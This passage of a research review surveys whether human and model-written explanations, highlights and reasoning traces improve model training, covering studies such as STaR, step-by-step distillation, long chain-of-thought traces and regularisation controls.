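Guessing would score 50% on shapes and 20% on birds. Writing a description at test time seems to have lowered accuracy on the birds, where the descriptions contained factual errors. Mu and colleagues suggest that the auxiliary target failed earlier because Andreas and colleagues used separate networks for the example images and the new image, and only the network for the examples learned from the descriptions.

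Twenty descriptions per species gave most of the benefit. These descriptions are explanations only in a loose sense, since people described individual photographs without mentioning the species. But they named features, such as belly or beak colour, that also distinguish species the network hasn't seen.

### Agents that explain their choices

The largest effects come from agents that learn by trial and error from rewards. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded an agent in a simulated room for choosing the one object out of four that was unique in some way, such as being the only green one. A program described the objects the agent approached and explained why each choice was right or wrong, and the agent learned to predict these sentences as an additional output.

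Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. In the three-dimensional version, agents without explanations did little better than chance. Learning to reconstruct the image, which supplies far more information, did not make up for the lack of explanations.

In another experiment, the rewards during training were ambiguous because the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose the object with the unique colour. When the explanations mentioned only one feature, such as texture, agents chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured that feature over the others.

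In a harder task, the agents had to experiment to find out which one feature of the objects mattered in each episode. They had three trials with a magic wand that could change an object's colour, shape or texture, then a fourth trial without the wand that carried ten times the reward. Only agents trained with explanations learned the task.

The content and timing of the explanations mattered. Explanations taken at random from other rooms gave no benefit, and explanations that fitted the room but ignored what the agent had just done helped much less. Giving the agent explanations as inputs did not help either. However, most comparisons used two to five training runs per condition, and the program's explanations were always accurate. Human explanations would be less reliable and far more expensive to supply in the same numbers.

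### Why the results differ

SNLI has many labeled examples, and T5 had already been trained on a large collection of web pages. Hase and Bansal suggest that, for some tasks, people may be unable to give such a model any information that it hasn't already learned or can't infer. By contrast, four pictures of shapes fit many possible patterns, and a description identifies the right one.

Explanations can also help when examples are plentiful. Lampinen and colleagues' agents had plenty of practice, but only the explanations showed which feature mattered. The practice was ambiguous in the same way as a set of photographs in which every cow stands on grass, where a model could learn to recognize either the cow or the grass.

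Explanations that supply missing information don't guarantee a benefit either. The three-choice version of CoS-E has only 7,610 training questions, and its better explanations state facts that the questions leave out. But learning that hikers carry backpacks doesn't help a model answer a question about kosher restaurants. By contrast, the descriptions of shapes use only about 30 words, and the same few features decide every odd-one-out task, so what a model learns from one explanation applies to many examples. The studies also differ in their models and in the quality of their explanations, so this comparison can't establish how much each condition matters.

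Direct comparisons with other ways of using explanations are rare. Hartmann and Sonntag found one for highlights. Models trained to predict the highlights as an extra output needed more training examples than models trained with an explanation penalty, and their results were slightly worse. Most of these experiments also used models that are very small by 2026 standards, and researchers now often train on rationales written by language models.

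A more recent paper, *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), found a benefit in language models trained to judge whether text is natural, comprehensive and on topic. Models trained with explanations did better than those trained on labels alone on most test datasets, including datasets they had not trained on. The naturalness results had only one exception, but they come from a single pass through the training data, so they may reflect faster learning rather than higher final accuracy. Andreas and colleagues saw this pattern in their word-editing task, where the network that also learned to write descriptions improved considerably faster than the others but finished three points below the same network without descriptions.

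## Do rationales written by language models teach better than human ones?

By 2022, large language models could write rationales themselves. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt contains a few questions with worked solutions, and the model imitates them by writing out intermediate steps before it answers a new question. This reduced the number of explanations people had to write from hundreds of thousands, as in e-SNLI, to about ten per task. A chain of thought is also supposed to help the model find an answer, whereas most human explanations justify one the annotator already has.

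### A model that learns from its own rationales

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used this ability to produce training data. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, is a loop:

1. Show the model a few questions with rationales and answers, and have it write a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. Keep the rationales that led to the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, add the correct answer as a hint and have it try again. Keep the new rationale if it ends in the correct answer, but delete the hint.
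4. Train the original model on everything kept, then repeat with the trained model writing the rationales.

Without the hints, the model would learn nothing from questions it can't already answer. The loop approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The gradient of the expected reward is

Σ E[1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x)]

where x is the question, r the rationale, ŷ the model's answer and y the correct one. A wrong answer multiplies its term by zero, which has the same effect as discarding the rationale.

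Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on CommonsenseQA, the set of five-choice questions for which Rajani and colleagues had collected human explanations. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 60.0% when trained on answers alone, 68.8% with the loop but no hints, and 72.5% with hints. GPT-3, about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% when trained on answers. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the loop raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.8% to 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them.

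Some of the CommonsenseQA gain comes from keeping the worked examples in the input during training, rather than from the rationales themselves. When the researchers left the examples out, the loop without hints reached 60.9%, barely better than training on answers.

The filter in step 2 also keeps some bad rationales, because a guess among five choices is right a fifth of the time. If a model reasoned soundly on 40% of the questions and guessed on the rest, 12 of every 52 rationales kept, or 23%, would come from lucky guesses. With yes/no questions, the share would be 43%. Sampling more varied rationales made this worse, because it produced more correct answers from bad reasoning. The starting model must also solve some problems unaided, and GPT-2 could not get started even on addition.

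Many later methods build on *STaR*. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several, including V-STaR, which trains a second model to judge solutions, and Lean-STaR, which adds informal reasoning to formal proofs. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the original loop as its main baseline, but notes that the loop often harms calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

### Learning a larger model's rationales

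A small model can also learn from the rationales of a large one. Training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher) is known as distillation. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, had PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, write a rationale for each training example. They then trained T5 models with the loss

L = L_label + λ L_rationale

This is the same kind of auxiliary target that Camburu and colleagues had used, but in a different format. One marker at the start of the input makes T5 write only the label, and another makes it write only the rationale. At test time the student writes only the label, so the rationales add no computation at that stage.

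The table gives accuracy in percent for a T5 with 220 million parameters, trained on all available examples. SVAMP consists of arithmetic word problems.

| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4 | 43.6 | 62.2 | 62.6 |
| PaLM's rationales as a separate output | 89.5 | 49.6 | 63.3 | 65.5 |
| PaLM's rationale and the label as one output | 88.9 | 43.5 | 61.4 | 63.0 |
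| A 20-billion-parameter model's rationales as a separate output | 89.1 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 63.0 |

The gains are modest except on ANLI, but the savings in data are larger. T5 trained with rationales on 12.5% of e-SNLI, 25% of ANLI, 75% of CommonsenseQA and 80% of SVAMP outperformed T5 trained with only labels on each full dataset. A T5 with 770 million parameters also beat PaLM itself on ANLI using 80% of the training data, although PaLM had seen only a few examples in its prompt.

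In the third row, where T5 had to write the rationale and then the label as one text, two of the four scores fell below the baseline. This suggests that the output format accounts for part of the difference from earlier work.

### Before the answer or after it?

In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) trained three small models on rationales from Mistral-7B, placed either before or after the label. All three did better on every dataset with the rationale after the label. If the models benefited from reasoning their way to an answer, they should have done better with the rationale first. The table gives GPT-2's accuracy in percent.

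| Training | CommonsenseQA | OpenbookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 63.1 | 60.2 | 59.1 |
| Rationale before the label | 67.2 | 69.7 | 66.3 |
| Rationale after the label | 70.9 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Shuffled rationale before the label | 34.6 | 41.6 | 32.9 |
| Shuffled rationale after the label | 69.6 | 70.2 | 70.6 |

A student model trained to give the label before the rationale can stop after the label, so it benefits from rationales in training without having to write any at test time. Shuffling the words of each rationale did almost no harm when the rationale came after the label. It severely hurt performance when the rationale came first, because the student then had to produce a jumble of words before it could answer.

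Wadhwa and colleagues used gradients to pick out the few words in each rationale that most influenced the label. Training the student model on those words alone worked about as well as training it on full rationales. Words picked by people helped less. On QuaRel, GPT-2 reached 67.1% with the words people picked and 71.3% with those picked automatically. This fits the view that the rationale acts here as a richer label, one that identifies the concepts linking the question to the answer.

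In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) found that training changed whether models did better writing the rationale first or the answer first. The models judged whether a picture supports a sentence. Before training, Qwen-VL recognised contradictions much better when it wrote the rationale first, with an F-score of 79.2 against 52.1. The researchers then trained Qwen-VL and a second model, LLaVA, on 100,000 examples with rationales in both orders. After training, both models scored 1 to 5 points higher on all three labels when they answered first.

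Unlike competition mathematics problems, these questions need at most a step or two of reasoning, which a trained network can do without generating intermediate text.

### Long reasoning traces

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, which write thousands of words before answering. *Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (2025) divides their reasoning traces into four parts: restating the problem, exploring approaches, verifying the result and giving the final answer. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's researchers collected about 600,000 such traces, keeping only those with acceptable answers, and trained other models on them.

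Far fewer traces are enough for a large effect. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 16.7% to 56.7%, above the 44.6% of OpenAI's o1-preview. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that training on long traces leads to higher performance than training on short ones and makes later reinforcement learning more effective.

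Li and colleagues damaged 4,618 correct traces from QwQ in various ways to find out what the student learns from a trace. The table gives the student's average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Training traces | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Intact | 66.3 |
| Traces with wrong answers instead | 63.1 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0 |
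| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final solution | 49.5 |
| Irrelevant steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a trace matters more than its content. The student model still benefited from traces with a great deal of false arithmetic, but lost the whole benefit when the steps no longer followed from one another. However, the tests are small. AIME has only 30 problems, and three of them account for most of the gap between correct and wrong traces. Performance also collapsed when all the digits were random, so content does matter at some point.

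Consistent with this, *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that heavily shortening traces does less damage when it keeps the sequence of steps than when it merges steps or rewrites the whole solution.

### How wrong can a useful trace be?

Yu and colleagues repeated the test of training on wrong answers at a larger scale. Qwen3-4B attempted 3,000 problems 16 times each, producing 22,222 correct traces and 25,778 incorrect ones. On mathematics tests, student models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on correct ones.

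Yu and colleagues also trained two models only on problems the models could already solve at least seven times out of eight. Both improved about as much as when trained on 3,000 random problems. The traces can't have helped much by supplying the answers, so the researchers argue that the traces mainly teach a way of working, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going.

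A wrong answer doesn't imply bad reasoning throughout, though. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) examined ten traces with wrong answers from Gemma-2-27B and found only minor faults in six. Of ten traces with correct answers, four were fundamentally flawed. The researchers then had the model write thoroughly bad solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these into the training data of a smaller Gemma model. Before training, the smaller model scored 12% on MATH, a set of competition problems. After training, it scored 23% with no bad solutions in the data, 18% when a quarter were bad, 14% when half were bad and 8% when all were bad. Student models can evidently tolerate minor errors in mostly sound reasoning, but training only on reasoning that is wrong throughout makes them worse.

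The training loss matters too. The usual loss for each word is −log p, where p is the probability the student gives it. Some researchers prefer −p. The two are related by

∇(−log p) = (1/p) ∇(−p)

so the usual loss gives a word with a probability of 0.1 ten times the weight it has under −p. Yu and colleagues found that −p worked better on short solutions, where they think unlikely words are mostly noise. On traces averaging 9,062 tokens it did much worse. Unlikely words are more common there and often mark a turn in the reasoning, such as going back to try another approach. Two students trained on these traces with −p wrote more than 20,000 tokens per answer, compared with 13,000 to 14,000 under the usual loss, perhaps because they had not learned when to stop.

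### People and models explain the same problems

Chandra and colleagues also compared human and generated solutions directly. The table gives test accuracy in percent for Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. MBPP is a set of programming tasks.

| Training solutions | MATH, 2B | MATH, 9B | GSM8K, 2B | MBPP, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 17 | 30 | 29 | 22 |
| Human, paraphrased by a model | 20 | 37 | – | 28 |
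| Generated, correct answer | 23 | 34 | 38 | 29 |
| Generated, wrong answer | 19 | 32 | 40 | 26 |

The human solutions were correct, yet the student learned least from them in every column. Chandra and colleagues think the reason is style. Generated text is closer to what the student would write itself, and on MATH the student's loss at the start of training was 0.57 on correct generated solutions and 0.86 on human ones. Paraphrasing supports this explanation because it kept the human reasoning and changed the wording. But it made the text only slightly more predictable for the student, so something else, such as clearer steps, may also have helped.

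The figures are the highest test scores reached during training, and MATH has only 500 test problems, so gaps of two or three points on it could be due to chance. The gap on GSM8K is more convincing because that test set has 1,319 problems.

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) asked former mathematics competitors to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in great detail. Qwen2.5-32B solved 5.5% of a set of recent competition problems after training on these solutions, and 19.3% after training on traces from the language model QwQ for the same 50 problems.

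The volunteers revised their solutions three times, first adding headings such as "But wait..." to mark obstacles, then adding simple special cases, and finally trying to imitate the exploratory order of a model's trace. None of the revisions helped. When a language model edited the last version, accuracy rose to 10.0%. But machine authorship alone wasn't enough, since nearly 5,000 solutions from a model not trained for long reasoning gave only 11.5%.

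Du and colleagues noticed that people usually write a solution after finding it, and state conclusions before the steps that support them. A model that writes one word at a time can't use a step it hasn't written yet. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) exploits this difference by moving each intermediate conclusion in front of its reasoning, so that people can still follow a reasoning trace but a rival's model should learn less from it.

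QwQ had some advantages in the comparison. It comes from the same model family as the student, and the researchers chose each of its traces from 512 attempts. The result therefore shows that these traces suited this student far better than expert solutions did, but it doesn't show that people can't write good traces.

Readers may also prefer generated rationales. In Zelikman and colleagues' study, 20 online workers were 74% more likely to favour STaR's rationales over human ones for CommonsenseQA. But the human rationales set a low standard because they came from CoS-E, where many explanations are poor.

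### Labels for individual steps

One of the traces with a correct answer that Chandra and colleagues examined counts the ways to choose a programme of four courses from six, if English and at least one of two mathematics courses are compulsory. Gemma counted the three programmes that include both mathematics courses, then counted the same three twice more and added 3 + 3 + 3 to get 9. The correct answer is also 9, because three programmes include both mathematics courses and six include just one.

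A filter that checks only the answer keeps this trace. Supervising individual steps, often called process supervision, would mark the second and third counts as wrong. Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) studied this approach. A step label records whether a step is correct, whereas a rationale gives a reason. Step labels can be used to judge rationales a model has already written.

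The best-known published recipes for reasoning models mainly reward final answers, without checking each reasoning step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded for correct answers and the right format, whatever its reasoning contained, and that Kimi K1.5 also relied largely on final answers. Checking an answer takes much less work than judging every step of a trace with thousands of words, but this kind of training doesn't require the steps to be valid.

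### Writing with the answer in view

STaR's hints show a model the answer before it writes a rationale. The hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 3.7 points, but they also increased the share of training questions used from 70% to 87%, so the gain may come from the additional questions.

*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) used only rationales of this kind. The task was to find a structure or a change in a series of medical images and draw a box around it. A large model was given the images, the question and the correct box, and explained why the box was right without mentioning that it had been given the answer. A medical expert accepted 98% of 2,000 sampled rationales.

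The researchers measured overlap, the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes as a percentage of their combined area. For a student with 4 billion parameters, average overlap was 71.4% after training on boxes alone and 75.0% after training on rationales and boxes. Nearly all of the gain came from tasks that require comparing images. Overlap rose by 15 to 16 points for finding what had changed between two scans and by 6.5 points for tracking an object, but fell by 2 to 3 points on three other tasks. A 27-billion-parameter student reached 77.2%, compared with 72.6% for the best earlier model. The two 4-billion-parameter students were each trained only once, with somewhat different settings, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

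Dukre and colleagues then tested whether the student used its rationales. Overlap fell by 2.9 points when the student had to answer immediately, and by 12.2 when it was given a rationale from another task. The text therefore influences the box, but a misleading text can lower overlap even if the student normally relies mostly on the images, and the researchers do not treat the rationales as a record of the student's computation.

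### Why a useful trace need not be faithful

Puduppully and colleagues studied how traces relate to answers in artificial arithmetic problems, where a program can check every step. In one problem, a salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that adds the number of manatees where it should add the number of glands per manatee gets the right number from an invalid step.

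They trained small models on valid traces only. On problems no longer than those in training, correct answers nearly always came with valid traces. On the hardest problems, which were longer, 31.6% of correct answers came with invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, so a reader would have had to check which quantities each step used to find the mistake.

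Another model trained on problems that were each paired with a different problem's trace, followed by the right answer to the original problem. It never wrote a valid trace, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar length, including nearly all of those with up to four operations. It must have worked these out internally while writing an irrelevant trace. On problems with fifteen operations, its accuracy dropped to 20%, compared with 99% for the model trained on valid traces, so longer problems required a relevant trace.

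The researchers also tried a milder change, shuffling 10% of the tokens in the training traces' sentences. None of the traces the model then wrote passed the checks, but its accuracy on the hardest problems was 60%, about the same as with intact traces. Shuffling 30% of the tokens cut that accuracy to 28%.

Training rewards a trace for making the correct answer more likely, whether or not the trace describes how the model reached that answer. A trace may help by storing an intermediate result in a form no reader would recognise, or just by giving the network more computation before it answers. Wadhwa and colleagues found that even meaningless tokens in front of the label improved GPT-2's accuracy, though by less than real rationales did. A valid trace might still be unfaithful, since a model could find the answer one way and write out a textbook derivation that it never used.

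## Do the gains come from the content of the rationales?

Language models can learn from reasoning traces full of false arithmetic, and GPT-2 benefited even from meaningless tokens. A method that uses human rationales may likewise beat its baseline because of something else that changed at the same time, rather than because of the rationales' content.

### Other reasons a method can win

There are four main possibilities, each with its own control:

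- An extra loss term or constraint can act as general regularisation, because it makes the training labels harder to memorise whatever the rationales contain. The control is to train the same method on random highlights, or on explanations shuffled among the examples.
- A rationale method usually has more settings, so researchers may tune it more. The contrast method has µ, C and C_contrast, while an ordinary SVM has only C. The control is a baseline tuned just as thoroughly.
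- Rationales take work. Hartmann and Sonntag note that Zaidan and colleagues' annotators needed twice as long to label and highlight a review as to label it. The control gives the baseline as many extra labels as people could have produced in the same time.
- If a model reads explanations as inputs, label leakage can reveal the answer. The control withholds the explanations at test time.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) describes two kinds of wrong highlight besides random ones for Decoy MNIST, a set of digit images with a grey square in one corner. Arbitrary masks cover neither the digit nor the square, and test whether a mask helps regardless of what it covers. Incomplete masks cover only the lower half of the square, and test how careful annotators have to be.

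Some researchers check for leakage by shuffling explanations at test time, but this is a weaker test than withholding them. *Biological Reasoning-Informed Regression for Interpretable Regulatory DNA Activity Prediction* (2026) describes a model that predicts the activity of DNA sequences from a prompt and a written rationale. Swapping the rationales among the test sequences reduced the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.82 to 0.02. A model given only the prompt had reached 0.69, so the full model must have relied almost entirely on the rationale. But this doesn't rule out leakage, because swapping rationales that simply stated the answer would have caused the same drop.

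### Highlights that nobody made

After reproducing the gain from human highlights on film reviews, Yessenalina and colleagues produced highlights automatically in three ways. The first used OpinionFinder, an existing program trained on news articles, to find positive and negative phrases. They extended each phrase to the whole sentence and kept the sentence only if its opinion agreed with the review's label. The second did the same with a list of about 8,000 words marked as positive, negative or neutral. The third picked a quarter of the sentences at random. All figures in the table are percentages, and overlap is the F-score for agreement with the human highlights.

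| Highlights | Sentences selected | Overlap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 88.6 |
| Random sentences | 25.0 | 27.3 | 90.0 |
| Word list | 38.7 | 52.6 | 91.4 |
| OpinionFinder | 22.8 | 49.5 | 91.8 |
| Human, extended to whole sentences | 24.7 | – | 91.3 |
| Human and OpinionFinder | – | – | 92.5 |

OpinionFinder's highlights were as useful as the human ones, and combining the two was significantly better than using the human highlights alone. Some of OpinionFinder's choices were better than the annotator's. For example, one positive review calls a film "just about impossible to hate". The annotator highlighted "impossible to hate", but OpinionFinder did not. Highlighting the phrase misleads an SVM that weighs each word separately, because "impossible" and "hate" are both negative.

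Random sentences produced a gain of 1.4 points, about half the 2.8 points from the human sentences. The random sentences had useful content too, so the gain should not all be attributed to regularisation. The contrast method gives each deleted sentence the label of its review, and about a quarter of all sentences contain something the annotator highlighted. In product reviews, which are shorter and consist mostly of opinion, random sentences raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points, about as much as the other automatic highlights did. Yessenalina and colleagues suspect that almost any sentence in such a review is a good rationale.

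They tuned the method as thoroughly for one kind of highlight as for another, so tuning can't explain why human highlights beat random ones on the film reviews. It might explain part of the difference between random highlights and no highlights.

The content of the highlights therefore mattered, but nobody had to supply it review by review. Word lists and the training data for OpinionFinder already contained much of the same knowledge. These resources were available because many researchers had already worked on sentiment analysis, but someone who wants to identify the causes of aviation incidents can't download a list of words for each cause.

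### Random regions of a picture

In visual question answering, random cues did as well as human ones. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested two similar methods, HINT and Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. HINT trains a network to rank the regions of a picture as people do. SCR penalises a network if an unimportant region affects the correct answer more than an important one does, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more.

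The researchers left both methods unchanged and replaced the cues. For irrelevant cues, they gave a region with human importance s the value 1 − s. For random cues, they gave each region a random number between 0 and 1, which either stayed fixed or changed with every pass through the data. The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over five runs, on VQA-CP, the dataset in which the most common answers change between training and testing.

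| Cues | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (same baseline) | 40.1 | 40.1 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

Test results did not differ significantly between cues, but all were significantly better than the baseline. Human cues made the networks somewhat more likely to rely on the relevant regions. Even so, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three regions that people considered most relevant.

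Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from regularisation. The baseline has learned which answers are common for each type of question, and any disturbance that makes it forget them helps on VQA-CP. This would explain the lower training accuracy, and why every variant did worse on VQAv2, where the common answers stay the same. The baseline scored 64.4% there, and the networks trained with cues scored between 59.1% and 61.5%. A network that had learned to use the right part of the picture should have done well on both datasets.

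They then tried to get the same gain without any cues by using the loss

L = L(p, a) + λ L(p, 0)

where p is the network's list of scores for all possible answers, a is the list of correct scores and λ is 1. The second term pushes every score towards zero, including the score of the correct answer. Applying this term to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave 48.9% accuracy on VQA-CP, and applying it to all of them gave 48.2%.

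The reason this works is less clear. If an answer is correct for a fraction q of similar examples, the ordinary loss is lowest when the answer's score is q. Adding the second term moves that minimum to q/2. Halving every score doesn't change which answer scores highest, so the benefit probably comes from what happens during training rather than from where the new loss is lowest.

*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) objects that such experiments hide the real benefit of visual cues. The network uses features that another program extracted from the picture, and these often lack the relevant object. The cues can also be wrong. In one training set, matching objects to cues by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching them by meaning marked 2.6. If half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, good and random cues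 differ less than they should. Better cues might therefore add something, but the original eight-point gain didn't depend on them.

### Penalising every gradient

Researchers penalised gradients long before they combined such penalties with rationales. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) added a term to the loss that depends on how quickly the outputs change with the inputs. They reasoned that a network will generalise better if small changes in its input don't alter its output. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) reports that such penalties consistently improve image classification, especially when there is little training data, which is also when researchers often recommend rationales.

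The explanation penalty of Ross and colleagues becomes a penalty of this kind if its mask is random. Let g_d be the gradient for input number d, and let the mask A_d be 1 or 0 with equal probability, drawn afresh each time. The average penalty is then

λ Σ_d E[A_d] g_d² = (λ/2) Σ_d g_d²

which is a penalty on all the gradients at half strength. If a study compares a masked penalty only with no penalty, some of the gain may come from smaller gradients in general. To measure what the masks contribute, it also needs a random mask or a penalty on every input.

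### When the highlight has to be in the right place

A general penalty can't solve every problem. One example is the two-feature classifier from the section on gradient penalties, where x₁ is real evidence and x₂ is a shortcut. Both features equal 1 in a positive training example, so the classifier is 90% confident if its weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 2.2. The table shows the weights with the smallest penalty and the score they give a positive test example in which the shortcut is misleading (x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1).

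| Penalised feature | w₁ | w₂ | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 (correct) |
| Both equally | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 (undecided) |
| Real evidence | 0 | 2.2 | −2.2 (wrong) |

All three classifiers fit the training example equally well, but only marking the shortcut gives the right result. A random mask that keeps changing has the same effect on average as penalising both features.

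Experiments with planted shortcuts point the same way. Lampinen and colleagues' agents, for example, gained nothing from explanations taken from other rooms. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) planted misleading features in three datasets. At every training set size, networks trained with explanations did better on clean test data than networks trained without them or with gradient regularisation.

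These results are compatible with those of Shrestha and colleagues. In VQA-CP, the shortcut is the link between a type of question and its usual answer, so marks on the picture don't separate the shortcut from the evidence, and weakening the network's memory of common answers is enough. In Decoy MNIST, the shortcut is in the picture next to the digit, so penalizing the whole picture weakens the network's use of both. But planted shortcuts come with perfect masks, so these experiments show how much a correct highlight can achieve and give little evidence about the highlights that annotators usually provide.

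### Tests on unfamiliar text

In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran the broadest test of human highlights on ordinary text under distribution shift. They trained a transformer with an explanation penalty on short film reviews and tested it on other kinds of review. They also trained it on e-SNLI and tested it on MNLI. For the penalty, they combined three kinds of attribution map with six measures of the distance between map and highlight. The table shows results for the average absolute difference, the measure that worked best for reviews. Scores are averages over three runs, given as percent accuracy for reviews and as F-scores out of 100 in the last two columns.

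| Attribution map | Short film reviews (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | e-SNLI (familiar) | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |

None of the penalties improved results significantly on familiar data, but many did on unfamiliar data, so testing only on familiar reviews would have missed the benefit of the highlights. The gain on long film reviews is the largest but is uncertain, because the baseline's accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across runs.

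These comparisons don't include random highlights, so regularisation could still account for part of the gain. Adding an extra loss term didn't always help, though. When a separately trained module supplied the attribution maps, the same human highlights lowered the e-SNLI score with all six distance measures.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the annotators' highlights with marks on every word in existing sentiment lexicons. With the input-times-gradient map, accuracy was 92.0% on Amazon, 94.1% on Yelp and 95.8% on long film reviews, almost the same as with human highlights. This agrees with what Yessenalina and colleagues found twelve years earlier. Models trained with the lexicons did worse on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation or typos. Only one of the six failed less often on average than the model without a penalty, compared with three of the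 six trained on human highlights.

When the examples to highlight were chosen at random, accuracy on long film reviews fell and then rose as more were highlighted. It was 92.4% with 5% of the training examples highlighted, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If each highlight simply added information, accuracy should have risen steadily, but with so few runs, much of this variation may be chance. Highlighting the examples in which no word had a high attribution score worked better, reaching 96.5% with only 5% highlighted.

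To compare labelling with highlighting for equal amounts of work, Joshi and colleagues timed online workers on 200 reviews. Labelling took 141 seconds per review, highlighting a review with a known label took 110, and doing both took 263. When they started from 1,000 labelled reviews, half an hour of highlighting improved accuracy on unfamiliar reviews about as much as 24 hours of labelling.

This ratio is hard to believe, since half an hour is enough time for 16 highlights and 24 hours is enough for 615 labels. Another test in the same paper suggests that neither amount of annotation helped much. It uses film reviews that people had edited to change the label, and measures how often a model classifies both the original and the edited version correctly. The figure was 71.8% with no extra annotation, 72.2% after half an hour of highlighting and 71.6% after 24 hours of labelling. After 48 hours,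 it was 77.1% with labelling alone and 78.7% with labelling and highlighting.

Some reported gains may disappear with more runs. Kamp and colleagues found improvements in 27 of 56 combinations of model and task. Extra tuning is unlikely to be the cause, because they used nearly the same default settings throughout. But their percentages imply that only ten of the 27 improvements were consistent when they resampled the three runs of each model. For images, *CAMAL* (2026) supervises attention with outlines of objects, and concludes that the main benefit is better attention, with "more modest and context-dependent" gains on the task itself.

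### Random words in place of explanations

For free-text rationales, the corresponding control is to replace the rationale with meaningless text. *Regularization Through Reasoning* did this with explanations that larger models had written for ratings of conversations. Training with random dictionary words instead of the explanations was little or no better than training on labels alone. Random words taken from the real explanations did help, and helped more when they came from explanations of the same rating, but the original explanations worked best.

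The paper suggests that the random words act as noise that prevents overfitting, but dictionary words should then have worked just as well. More likely, an explanation's vocabulary carries information about the rating even when the word order is lost, as in Wadhwa and colleagues' experiments with shuffled rationales. The first 25 to 50 words of each explanation gave most of the benefit, and explanations usually began with the verdict. Explanations of the larger model's confidence in its rating worked about as well as explanations of the rating itself. The student seems to have needed little more than a fuller statement of the label.

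*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2022) also considers whether writing rationales works as regularisation. In its experiments, rationales that only supported the correct answer made models more robust to shortcuts than rationales that also compared it with the alternatives. The two kinds of rationale also differ in length, so the difference in robustness may not come from their content alone.

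Random contexts that training can adjust may even do better than explanations written by people. In ExpBERT, BERT reads each sentence together with a list of human explanations, 128 of them for one dataset. *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) replaced the list with adjustable random contexts, and accuracy rose by 1.15% on average. Using the random contexts and the human explanations together brought no further benefit. The contexts don't remain meaningless once training has adjusted them, so the result shows that the model can learn something at least as useful as the explanations without being given them.

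Extra text does not always help. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* that training language models with rationales sometimes lowers performance, and that the effect depends on task difficulty.

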